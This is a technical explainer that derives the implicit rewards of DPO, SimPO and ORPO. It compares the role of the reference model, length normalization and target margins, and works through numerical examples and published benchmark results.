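# Reference-free preference optimization: the implicit rewards of SimPO and ORPO

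## How DPO turns a policy into a reward, and what the reference model does

Preference optimization methods fine-tune a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with which response a person or another model judged better. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses two copies of the model, one being trained and one frozen. It scores a response by how much training has raised or lowered its probability relative to the frozen copy. Two methods introduced in 2024, SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) and ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), drop the frozen copy and compute the score from the trained model alone.

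### From comparisons to rewards

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x, the probability of a whole response y of T tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x, y_1) · … · π(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_T−1)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of T terms, none of them positive, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones. In reinforcement learning the model is called a policy, which is why it is written as π.

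Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises log π(y|x) on a collection of good responses, so its results depend on the quality of that collection. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) compared human-written reference translations with the output of ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. Two automatic scorers rated ALMA's version above the human one 73 and 60 percent of the time for translation into English, and 42 and 35 percent of the time for translation out of English. A model that imitates such references has little room to surpass them, and the SFT loss does not directly lower the probability of a response that is nearly right.

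A preference pair supplies the contrast. It consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Turning pairs into a training signal takes some assumption about how judges choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and the probability that a judge picks y_w over y_l is

exp r(x, y_w) / (exp r(x, y_w) + exp r(x, y_l)) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

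where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Only the difference counts. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices as they were, and DPO depends on exactly this.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate network on the recorded choices to estimate r. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to write responses that the network scores highly.

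### The KL-regularized objective and its optimum

Maximizing expected reward and nothing else has a bad solution. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best policy under that objective puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, so a better reward model does not cure it. RLHF therefore subtracts a cost:

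maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and β > 0 sets its weight. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the KL penalty: a learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, and the penalty keeps the policy's output varied.

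The objective has an exact solution. Put both terms under one expectation and divide by −β, which turns the maximization into a minimization of

E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Now move the reward inside the logarithm, so that the denominator becomes π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Summed over all responses, that denominator does not come to one. Its sum is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

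and dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity left to minimize is KL(π‖π_r) − log Z(x). The log Z(x) term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π_r is the unique optimum.

Suppose only three responses are possible, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, Z is 2.79, and the optimal policy assigns probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β = 0.1, it assigns more than 99.9 percent of the probability to the third response. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, however high the reward.

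Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The result is older than DPO and is still used. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof for an agent's whole trajectories.

### The DPO loss

Nobody can compute Z(x) directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^450 responses of exactly 100 tokens, and the sum runs over all lengths. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward instead of the policy:

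r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example above, the log ratio for the third response is log(0.53/0.2) = 0.97, and adding log 2.79 = 1.03 recovers its reward of 2. Any reward is thus the log ratio of its optimal policy to the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and drops out of the difference. What remains goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. Replacing the unknown optimal policy with the policy in training, π, and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

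L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

The DPO loss is an ordinary classification loss, averaged over the preference pairs in the dataset. Training uses no separate reward network and does not sample from the policy. The implicit reward is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Each gradient step raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x). The step is weighted for each pair, and the weight is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and close to zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

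Reward functions that differ by a term depending only on the prompt fit the same preferences equally well and share one optimal policy. From each class of these equivalent functions, the DPO form selects the one whose partition function equals 1. In the three-response example, that function assigns rewards of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 instead of 0, 1 and 2. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every class contains exactly one such function if the reference model gives every response some probability, so the DPO form loses no generality.

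However, DPO and RLHF are equivalent only at their optima, and this assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the choices and that there is enough data to determine the reward. In practice, the set of pairs is finite, and the loss depends only on the probabilities of the responses in those pairs. The loss has no term that measures the KL divergence over responses sampled from the policy. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) mention IPO, a variant meant to correct DPO's tendency to overlook the KL regularization and overfit.

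### What the reference model contributes

The reference model sets the zero point of the implicit reward. When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2. After that, a positive reward means that training has made a response more likely than it was. A fluent, commonplace answer gets no extra reward for having been probable before training. If the score were the log-probability alone, that answer would start with a higher score than less probable ones.

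It also penalizes departures from the starting model. For the two rewards in a pair to differ by 1, the log ratios must differ by 10 when β is 0.1 and by 100 when β is 0.01, so a small β allows large departures. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models at several values of β and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. They used its length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

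| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate |

Earlier work on both models used a β of 0.1, which looks too strict here. The differences in the middle of the table are small for a benchmark of about 800 prompts, so they are less certain than the collapse at the bottom. With smaller β, Liu and colleagues also found that a larger share of tokens had probabilities far from the reference model's, which they consider a likely source of the instability.

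Keeping the policy close to the reference model can limit how much it improves, because the reference is usually the model that training is meant to improve. Liu and colleagues tried stronger models as the reference, but these helped only when they were similar to the model being trained.

Finally, the reference model reduces the effect of length on the reward. Suppose two responses have 50 and 200 tokens, with an average log-probability of −1 per token under the reference model. Their total log-probabilities are −50 and −200, a gap of 150 that has nothing to do with quality. If training then raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, the log ratios are 1 and 4. The gap shrinks to 3 because both log-probabilities in each ratio scale with the number of tokens, and the subtraction removes what they share. The remaining gap favors the longer response. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*,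 likewise conclude that DPO's log ratio counteracts length bias implicitly, but less thoroughly than dividing by the number of tokens.

### Why drop it

The simpler of the two usual reasons for dropping the reference model is to save memory and processing time. Xu and colleagues overstate the general case when they argue that DPO needs twice the memory, to store two models, and twice the processing time, to run both. Only the trained copy needs gradients, and since the preference pairs do not change, one can run the reference model over them once and store the results. Meng and colleagues concede in a footnote that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if programmers separated the two models' computations, although the standard implementations do not. The savings they measured with SimPO were well short of half.

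Another reason to drop the reference model is that DPO's reward depends on it, while generation depends only on the trained policy's likelihoods, so the two can rank responses differently. Suppose a chosen and a rejected response of equal length have log-probabilities of −60 and −40 under the reference model, and −55 and −42 under the policy after training. With β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.2, so DPO ranks the pair correctly, but the policy is still over 400,000 times more likely to generate the rejected response. Meng and colleagues hypothesize that this mismatch hurts performance, and they observed it in a large share of training pairs. They instead train on the average log-probability per token, which they treat as an approximation to the quantity that guides generation. The approximation is better for beam search, which commonly ranks candidate texts by that average, than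 for plain sampling.

The mismatch follows from the KL-regularized objective, not from a mistake in DPO's algebra. At the optimum, the policy's odds of y_w against y_l are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp((r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β). If the reference model makes the worse response 10 times as likely as the better one and that factor is e, the optimal policy still makes the worse response about 3.7 times as likely. An objection to this result is therefore an objection to the KL penalty at that β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. Whether the policy should stay that close depends on how good the reference model is.

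### The earlier reference-free losses

Training on preferences without a reference model is slightly older than DPO. In April 2023, *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) scored each of several responses by p, its log-probability divided by its length, which is SimPO's reward up to a constant factor. The loss sums max(0, p_i − p_j) over every pair in which response i is worse than response j but scores higher, and adds an SFT term on the best response. In a human evaluation against a model trained by PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm of RLHF, the RRHF model had 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses. Yuan and colleagues also noted that the trained model can double as a reward model. They justified omitting the KL penalty by saying that RRHF samples its responses before training, so the term degenerates. This argument is not convincing, because DPO also trains on fixed responses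 and is still sensitive to β.

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) appeared in May 2023, the same month as the DPO paper. Its loss has two terms. The first, max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)), is zero once the log-probability of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected response by at least δ. The second is a cross-entropy term on a good target text, which keeps the policy near the SFT model much as a KL penalty would, without an extra copy of the weights. The log-probabilities are summed over tokens, not averaged. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human preference pairs for summarization, the summaries kept getting longer and their length never converged. Even the checkpoint they selected for quality averaged 41 words, compared with 24 after SFT and 27 for the human-written summaries. They attributed this to the data, which came from other models. Training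 on the SFT model's own samples did converge, but at 37 to 39 words.

Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which Xu and colleagues published in January 2024, starts from DPO itself. Replace the reference model with a uniform distribution, which gives every response the same probability, and the reference terms cancel:

−log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x))

In support, Xu and colleagues proved that this loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on a DPO loss whose reference is an ideal policy that already matches the preferred data. The theorem does not cover DPO as people usually run it, with the starting model as the reference. A uniform distribution also contains no information about the starting model, and CPO adds an SFT term on the chosen responses to keep the policy near the preferred data.

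In March 2024, *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) added an odds-ratio penalty to the SFT loss, merging the two stages of training into one. SimPO followed in May, with the length-normalized log-likelihood as its reward and a target margin between the two responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts these methods with others, such as TR-DPO, that keep the reference model and update it during training. Liu and colleagues observe that the reference-free losses all needed some other form of regularization. In RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO, this includes a likelihood term on good responses. SimPO has no such term, and its loss doesn't refer to the starting model.

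## Derivations: the objective behind SimPO

SimPO's implicit reward is the average log-probability of a response's tokens, multiplied by a constant β:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) log π(y|x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The loss puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and subtracts a target margin γ:

L_SimPO = −E[log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)]

Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −60, and the rejected one has 150 tokens and a log-probability of −120. The per-token averages are −0.6 and −0.8. With β = 2, the rewards are −1.2 and −1.6, a gap of 0.4. The loss on this pair is 0.51 at γ = 0 and 1.04 at γ = 1.

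The gradient works as in DPO, but it uses average log-probabilities and weights each pair by σ(γ − gap). In the example, the weight is 0.40 at γ = 0 and 0.65 at γ = 1. The weight stays above zero however wide the gap becomes, so training on a pair does not stop at γ as it does at δ in SLiC-HF. According to Meng and colleagues, dividing by length also keeps long responses from dominating the gradient, as they can in DPO.

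Averages differ by much less than sums do, so SimPO needs a larger β than DPO. Meng and colleagues settled on these values for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Starting model | β | γ | γ/β | e^(γ/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

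The last column expresses γ as a ratio of token probabilities. The gap equals γ when the geometric mean of the chosen response's token probabilities is e^(γ/β) times that of the rejected response. This ratio is more than 2 for Mistral-Base but only 1.13 for Mistral-Instruct.

The ratio required by a given γ therefore depends on β. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that raising γ from 1 to 6 cut the win rate from 49 to 3 percent on pairs whose responses were similar in quality, but hardly mattered on pairs whose responses were very different in quality. They attribute this to the data. But they used β = 2 for the similar pairs and β = 10 for the different ones, so the ratio required at γ = 6 was 20 in the first case and 1.8 in the second, which may explain much of the difference.

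Fan and colleagues are more convincing on β, which does more than scale the reward. Without γ, the size of the gradient is proportional to βσ(−βΔ), where Δ is the difference in average log-probability. At Δ = 0.5, this factor is 0.38 for β = 5 and 0.07 for β = 10, so a large β in effect removes pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

### The link to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

DPO's loss comes from the KL-regularized objective, whereas Meng and colleagues built SimPO's loss from practical considerations, though a derivation exists for part of it. Without the margin and the division by |y|, SimPO's reward is β log π(y|x), and its loss is the preference term of CPO. Liu and colleagues proved that this simplified loss corresponds to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) gave the same proof in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* and applied it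 to SimPO.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning pays the policy a bonus for randomness:

maximize E[r(x, y)] + βH(π), with y drawn from π

The entropy H(π) = −E[log π(y|x)] is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and grows as the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The proof takes the same steps as the one for DPO, with weights exp(r/β) that no longer contain π_ref. The unique optimum is

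π_r(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y exp(r(x, y)/β)

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log π_r(y|x) + β log Z(x)

As in DPO, the second term cancels within a pair, which leaves the loss

−E[log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x))]

Liu and colleagues also proved that every reward function equals β log π for some policy π, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Çağatan and Akgün add that this policy is unique, and they extend the loss to rankings of more than two responses.

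Because Z(x) cancels, the loss constrains only the difference between the two log-probabilities. If both fall by the same amount, the loss stays the same and the lost probability goes to responses outside the data. DPO has the same weakness, which *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) connects to the missing partition function. The paper adds a penalty to both DPO and SimPO for changing the total probability of the responses in the data.

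### The entropy bonus as a uniform reference

If there are N possible responses and u gives each of them probability 1/N, then

KL(π‖u) = E[log π(y|x)] + log N = log N − H(π)

Since log N is a constant, an entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty toward the uniform distribution. Dropping the reference model from the loss therefore keeps the KL penalty in the corresponding objective but changes its target from the starting model to the uniform distribution, which contains no knowledge of language.

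A small example shows the effect. Suppose three responses are possible, with β = 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum with KL penalty | Optimum with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

B and C have the same reward, so under the KL penalty B stays three times as likely as C, as it was in the reference model. Under the entropy bonus, they become equally likely. C, which was rare in the reference model, gains most. Its probability rises by a factor of 4.2, compared with 1.6 under the KL penalty.

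This may be harmless or even useful with three sensible responses. But there are a great many possible strings of tokens, and almost all of them are nonsense. A reference model keeps nonsense rare whatever reward it gets. With an entropy bonus instead, only a low reward can keep it rare.

### Strings of unbounded length

The equivalence above needs a finite N. If responses can have any length, there are infinitely many, and no uniform distribution over them exists because equal probabilities would sum to either zero or infinity. Setting a maximum length makes a uniform distribution possible, but it is a strange reference. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each additional token multiplies the number of strings by about 32,000, so roughly 99.997 percent of all strings have exactly the maximum length.

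Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, raises the underlying problem for preference learning in general. A model never finishes writing an infinite string, but it can assign a little probability to each of many such strings, and together these can hold a large share of the total probability. Malladi also notes that the partition function may not exist unless length is bounded or the reward decays with length, a possibility the proof in the DPO paper doesn't address.

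DPO's partition function is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. This average is finite whenever the reward has an upper limit, but it can become infinite if the reward keeps growing with length and the reference model produces long responses often enough.

In the maximum-entropy version, Z(x) sums exp(r/β) over all strings without down-weighting improbable ones. If infinitely many strings have rewards above some floor, however low, the sum is infinite and there is no optimal policy. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, keeping the sum finite requires the reward of a typical string to fall by more than β log 32,000, or about 10.4β, with each additional token.

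These optima are also poor predictors of where a real training run ends. When Liu and colleagues tested the loss on summed log-probabilities, the best value of β was 100. At that value, a reward gap of 1 changes the optimal odds by 1 percent, so the optimal policy would be close to uniform over all strings and would write nonsense. But the trained model scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, up from 7.57 before training.

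Liu and colleagues suggest that the large β helped because higher entropy prevents degeneration. A simpler explanation is that a pair almost stops affecting training soon after the model ranks it correctly. At β = 100, the pair's weight in the gradient is practically zero once the chosen response's total log-probability is 0.1 higher than the rejected one's.

### Where length normalization comes from

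SimPO's division by |y| and its margin γ do not follow from the maximum-entropy proof. Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge this, calling both "post-hoc empirical modifications". The proof therefore does not fully support their section heading, "SimPO is the Maximum Entropy RL".

The SimPO paper justifies length normalization on the grounds that a reference-free reward lacks the partial correction for length that DPO's log ratio provides. In experiments, SimPO without normalization produces long, repetitive text, which supports the need for it.

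Çağatan and Akgün describe the step as scaling the temperature β with the length of the response, and one can check how far this goes toward a derivation. Let the objective pay a length-normalized entropy bonus:

maximize E[r(x, y) − (β/|y|) log π(y|x)]

Setting the derivative for each response equal to a common multiplier λ(x), which makes the probabilities sum to one, gives

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) log π(y|x) + λ(x) + β/|y|

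This is SimPO's reward plus a constant that cancels and a term β/|y| that does not cancel when the responses differ in length. At β = 2, β/|y| is 0.02 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.01 for one of 200. Length normalization can thus be nearly derived, although from a different objective than the one in the proof. Çağatan and Akgün use this objective in their online experiments.

Malladi starts from the data instead. Other models, not people, label many preference datasets, and these models tend to favor long responses. For some of them the reward grows in proportion to length. Malladi therefore writes the labeling model's reward as

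r_LM(x, y) = |y| r*(x, y)

where r* is a reward per token, free of the length bias. Training should maximize r*, so Malladi sets r*(x, y) = log π*(y|x)/|y| and puts the difference in r* between the two responses into the logistic function. The result is SimPO's loss with β = 1 and γ = 0.

Malladi acknowledges that the derivation works backward from the answer and that there is no reason to think r* obeys the Bradley–Terry model. If the labels follow that model with r_LM as the reward, the matching loss contains |y| r*, which is the summed log-probability again. The second equation also conflicts with the first. Log-probabilities are never positive, so r* cannot be positive either, and r_LM would tend to fall with length instead of growing. Adding a constant to r* for each prompt fixes this, and the constant cancels in the loss. The argument is best taken as a reason for length normalization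 when the labels have a known length bias, and it does not apply to labels without one.

### A charge per token

The constant that repairs Malladi's equation has a meaning of its own. None of these works derives it, but it follows from the definitions. Set γ = 0, assume a maximum length, and suppose that there is enough data for the implicit reward to match the true Bradley–Terry reward r up to a constant c(x) for each prompt:

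r(x, y) = (β/|y|) log π(y|x) + c(x)

Solving for the policy gives

π(y|x) = exp(|y|(r(x, y) − c(x))/β)

There is no Z(x) here to make the probabilities sum to one, so c(x) has to do it. Exactly one value works, because the sum falls steadily from infinity to zero as c rises. The policy now has the form exp(R/β) with R = |y|(r − c), and by the maximum-entropy proof it is the optimum of

E[|y|(r(x, y) − c(x))] + βH(π)

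with c fixed at that value. The policy earns r for each token it writes and pays c for each token. Since no probability exceeds 1, c is at least as high as the highest reward. Of two responses with equal rewards, the longer one is therefore less probable. Without normalization they would be equally probable.

So any Bradley–Terry reward still has a matching policy after normalization, which preserves one of the guarantees that Çağatan and Akgün prove. But that policy no longer maximizes r plus an entropy bonus.

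The factor |y| also makes the policy very sensitive to small differences in reward. Suppose there are only two possible responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 200, and β = 2. If their rewards are equal, their probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. If the longer response's reward is higher by 0.1, meaning that 52.5 percent of judges prefer it, its probability rises to 0.993. If the shorter response's reward is higher by 0.1, its probability rises above 0.999. For a response of 200 tokens, SimPO's β of 2 is equivalent to a β of 0.01 on the total log-probability, which is close to the best values that Liu and colleagues found for DPO.

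Length normalization also supplies a uniform reference that does exist. Consider a model that picks every token at random from the vocabulary of V tokens, with the end-of-text marker as one of them. A response of |y| tokens has probability V^(−|y|), and the probabilities add up to one without any maximum length. Using this model as the reference in a length-normalized DPO reward gives

(β/|y|) log(π(y|x)/V^(−|y|)) = (β/|y|) log π(y|x) + β log V

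The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels. SimPO is therefore exactly length-normalized DPO with a margin added and a reference model that picks each token uniformly at random. If the log-probabilities are summed instead of averaged, the term becomes β|y| log V, which cancels only when the two responses have the same length.

How much this reference matters depends on the reward for nonsense. If the roughly V^n nonsense strings of n tokens each have a reward lower by D than one good answer of the same length, then at the optimum their total probability is exp(n(log V − D/β)) times that of the good answer. With V = 32,000 and β = 2, the nonsense strings are together more probable than the good answer unless D exceeds 20.7, which would require judges to prefer the good answer by odds of a billion to one.

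Normalization does help, because without it the required D would grow with n. But preference datasets contain fluent responses, not random strings, so judges have no chance to reveal such odds. The theoretical optimum therefore cannot explain why SimPO models stay fluent. Meng and colleagues credit the small learning rate, the variety of the preference data and language models' ability to learn new things without forgetting old ones. All three concern how far training moves the model from its starting point, rather than the loss itself.

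### What the target margin does

Meng and colleagues borrow the margin γ from classification, where a larger margin often improves performance on new data, and note that such a term is known as a home advantage in extensions of the Bradley–Terry model. The analogy is loose because a home team has its advantage before the match starts, whereas SimPO gives the advantage to whichever response lost. As a result, the probabilities of the two outcomes no longer add up to one. If two responses have equal rewards and γ = 1, the formula gives each a 27 percent chance of winning. The remaining 46 percent would have to be ties, but the data contain no ties.

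The margin also changes what the reward means. Suppose a share p of judges prefers y_1 to y_2, so that the pair appears in the data in both orders. If d is the reward of y_1 minus that of y_2, the average loss is

−p log σ(d − γ) − (1 − p) log σ(−d − γ)

Setting its derivative to zero gives the condition

p σ(γ − d) = (1 − p) σ(γ + d)

At γ = 0 the solution is d = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds, and the reward gap says exactly how strong the preference is. A positive γ stretches the gaps:

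| Share preferring y_1 | Best gap, γ = 0 | Best gap, γ = 1 | Best gap, γ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.43 | 1.94 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 3.69 |

Someone who reads the gap of 1.43 as log-odds would conclude that 81 percent prefer y_1, when 70 percent do. The margin multiplies the log-odds by the largest factor when preferences are almost evenly split. This factor approaches (1 + e^γ)/2 as the split approaches 50-50, which is 1.9 for γ = 1. When preferences are nearly unanimous, the margin adds about γ to the log-odds.

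The two responses keep their order, but the best reward gaps for different pairs no longer add up. If 70 percent prefer the first response to the second and 70 percent prefer the second to the third, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 84 percent prefer the first to the third. At γ = 1, the best gaps for these three pairs are 1.43, 1.43 and 2.53, but the third gap would have to equal the sum of the first two, which is 2.86. No set of three rewards produces all three gaps, so even with unlimited data the trained reward is a compromise between them.

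Meng and colleagues suspected a trade-off of this kind between fitting the rewards and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated, but left it for later work. In their experiments, the win rate rose and then fell as γ increased.

In most preference datasets, each pair appears only once, with a single label. Widening the gap then always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is best at any γ. A larger γ keeps a pair's weight higher as its gap grows, so the pair influences training for longer. At a gap of 2, the weight is 0.12 for γ = 0 and 0.27 for γ = 1. The table therefore applies when similar pairs have conflicting labels, and a short training run may stop well before reaching those values.

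Two papers try to explain γ as coming from an implicit reference model. In *AlphaDPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replace DPO's reference model with a uniform distribution U and identify γ with β(log U(y_w|x) − log U(y_l|x)). But a uniform distribution gives both responses the same probability, so this difference is zero. Wu and colleagues answer that the two responses have different chances of selection because a reward model scores them differently. Those chances do differ, but this doesn't change the values of U. If U is uniform over the next token, the difference depends on the lengths of the two responses, and length normalization reduces it to zero.

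*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by assuming a different reference, a "good policy" that already prefers the chosen response in every pair by the same amount per token. SimPO is then length-normalized DPO with that policy as its reference. Such a policy can exist if the dataset has one pair per prompt, but not if the data rank three responses to one prompt, because the preference for the first over the third would have to be twice as large as each of the other two preferences. It also cannot exist if two judges disagree about the same pair. Building it requires the preference labels, so it does not serve as a starting model that the trained policy is kept close to.

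### SimPO as length-normalized DPO with a varying margin

A more useful comparison needs no imaginary reference. Length-normalized DPO keeps the real one and divides its log ratio by the number of tokens, so that the reward is (β/|y|) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Write d_ref for the reference model's own preference within a pair, on SimPO's scale:

d_ref = (β/|y_w|) log π_ref(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_ref(y_l|x)

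The difference between the two SimPO rewards is the difference between the two length-normalized DPO rewards plus d_ref. Substituting this into SimPO's loss gives

−log σ(difference in length-normalized DPO rewards − (γ − d_ref))

SimPO is therefore length-normalized DPO with a margin of γ − d_ref, which varies from pair to pair. This identity is exact for any fixed model used as π_ref.

Let β = 2 and γ = 1. If the starting model gives the chosen response an average log-probability of −0.8 and the rejected one −1.1, then d_ref is 0.6 and the margin is 0.4. If the two averages are swapped, the margin is 1.6. SimPO thus requires a larger change from the starting model when that model ranks the pair wrongly. At the first step, length-normalized DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, while SimPO gives these two pairs weights of 0.60 and 0.83.

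By the same identity, length-normalized DPO, written in terms of the policy's own likelihoods, is SimPO with d_ref in place of γ. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes this as an adaptive margin that gives more influence to pairs the reference model already distinguishes clearly.

Çağatan and Akgün also regard the reference model as an adaptive margin, but suggest that the margin is smaller on easy pairs and larger on hard ones. If an easy pair is one that the reference model ranks correctly, the algebra gives the opposite for DPO. Their description fits SimPO if the margin is measured as a change from the starting model.

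They also found that the reference model's log-probability difference, averaged over each batch of a DPO run, stayed within a narrow range. They infer that a constant such as γ can largely replace that difference. The batch averages are weak evidence for this, because they can be steady while individual pairs differ widely.

In *RainbowPO*, Zhao and colleagues interpolate between a constant margin γ and the reference model's margin d_ref by subtracting αd_ref + (1 − α)γ from the difference in SimPO rewards. Setting α = 0 gives SimPO, and α = 1 gives length-normalized DPO. In their tests, an intermediate value of α worked better than either 0 or 1.

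Keeping the reference model changes the optimal policy too. By the same steps as before, length-normalized DPO leads to

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(|y|(r(x, y) − c(x))/β)

The per-token penalty remains, but when all responses have the same reward, the optimal policy is now the reference model instead of one that generates random tokens. Nonsense therefore stays rare even if no judge rejects it.

Length normalization and dropping the reference model are thus separate choices, and several recent papers make only the first. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses length-normalized DPO with β = 5 to keep differences in length out of the reward gap. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a length-normalized loss with a reference model and a fixed margin of 0.1, which it compares to SimPO's. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also keeps the reference model, and its margin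 depends on how strongly the judge preferred the chosen response.

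## Derivations: the odds-ratio objective of ORPO

ORPO starts from the same quantity as SimPO, a response's average log-probability per token. It converts this average into odds, uses the odds to form a penalty, and combines that penalty with SFT. Hong and colleagues based the design on a small experiment of how SFT affects rejected responses.

### The pilot study

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, an open language model with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless dialogue. At every batch, they also measured the log-probability of the rejected responses, which were not used in training. It rose together with that of the chosen responses, and some rejected responses became more probable than the chosen ones.

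Hong and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss that SFT minimizes. The loss contains only the probabilities of the correct tokens, so in their view it does not directly penalize the other tokens. This is not quite right for single tokens, because the probabilities at each position add up to one, and raising the correct token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. The explanation works better for whole responses. Once a rejected response departs from the chosen one, its later tokens follow text that SFT never trains on, so their probabilities change only through generalization. Both responses are written as dialogue and address the same prompt, so learning one tends to make the other more probable.

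The problem with SFT is that it does little to separate the chosen response from the rejected one. The rise in both likelihoods is not harmful in itself, and much of it probably reflects the model learning to write dialogue. Unlikelihood training had earlier dealt with a similar problem, repetition, by penalizing the probability of unwanted tokens, such as those the model had just used. ORPO applies the idea to whole rejected responses, which removes the need to compile sets of unwanted tokens.

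### The loss

Let P(y|x) be the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

log P(y|x) = (1/|y|) log π(y|x)

The odds of a response are

odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x))

and the loss is

L_ORPO = E[−log P(y_w|x) − λ log σ(log(odds(y_w|x)/odds(y_l|x)))]

The ORPO objective adds the odds-ratio term L_OR, with weight λ, to the SFT term. Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for Phi-2 (2.7B).

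The pair from the SimPO example has average log-probabilities of −0.6 for the chosen response and −0.8 for the rejected one. The values of P are 0.55 and 0.45, the odds are 1.22 and 0.82, and the odds ratio is 1.49. The odds-ratio term is 0.51 and the SFT term is 0.60, so the loss at λ = 0.1 is 0.65.

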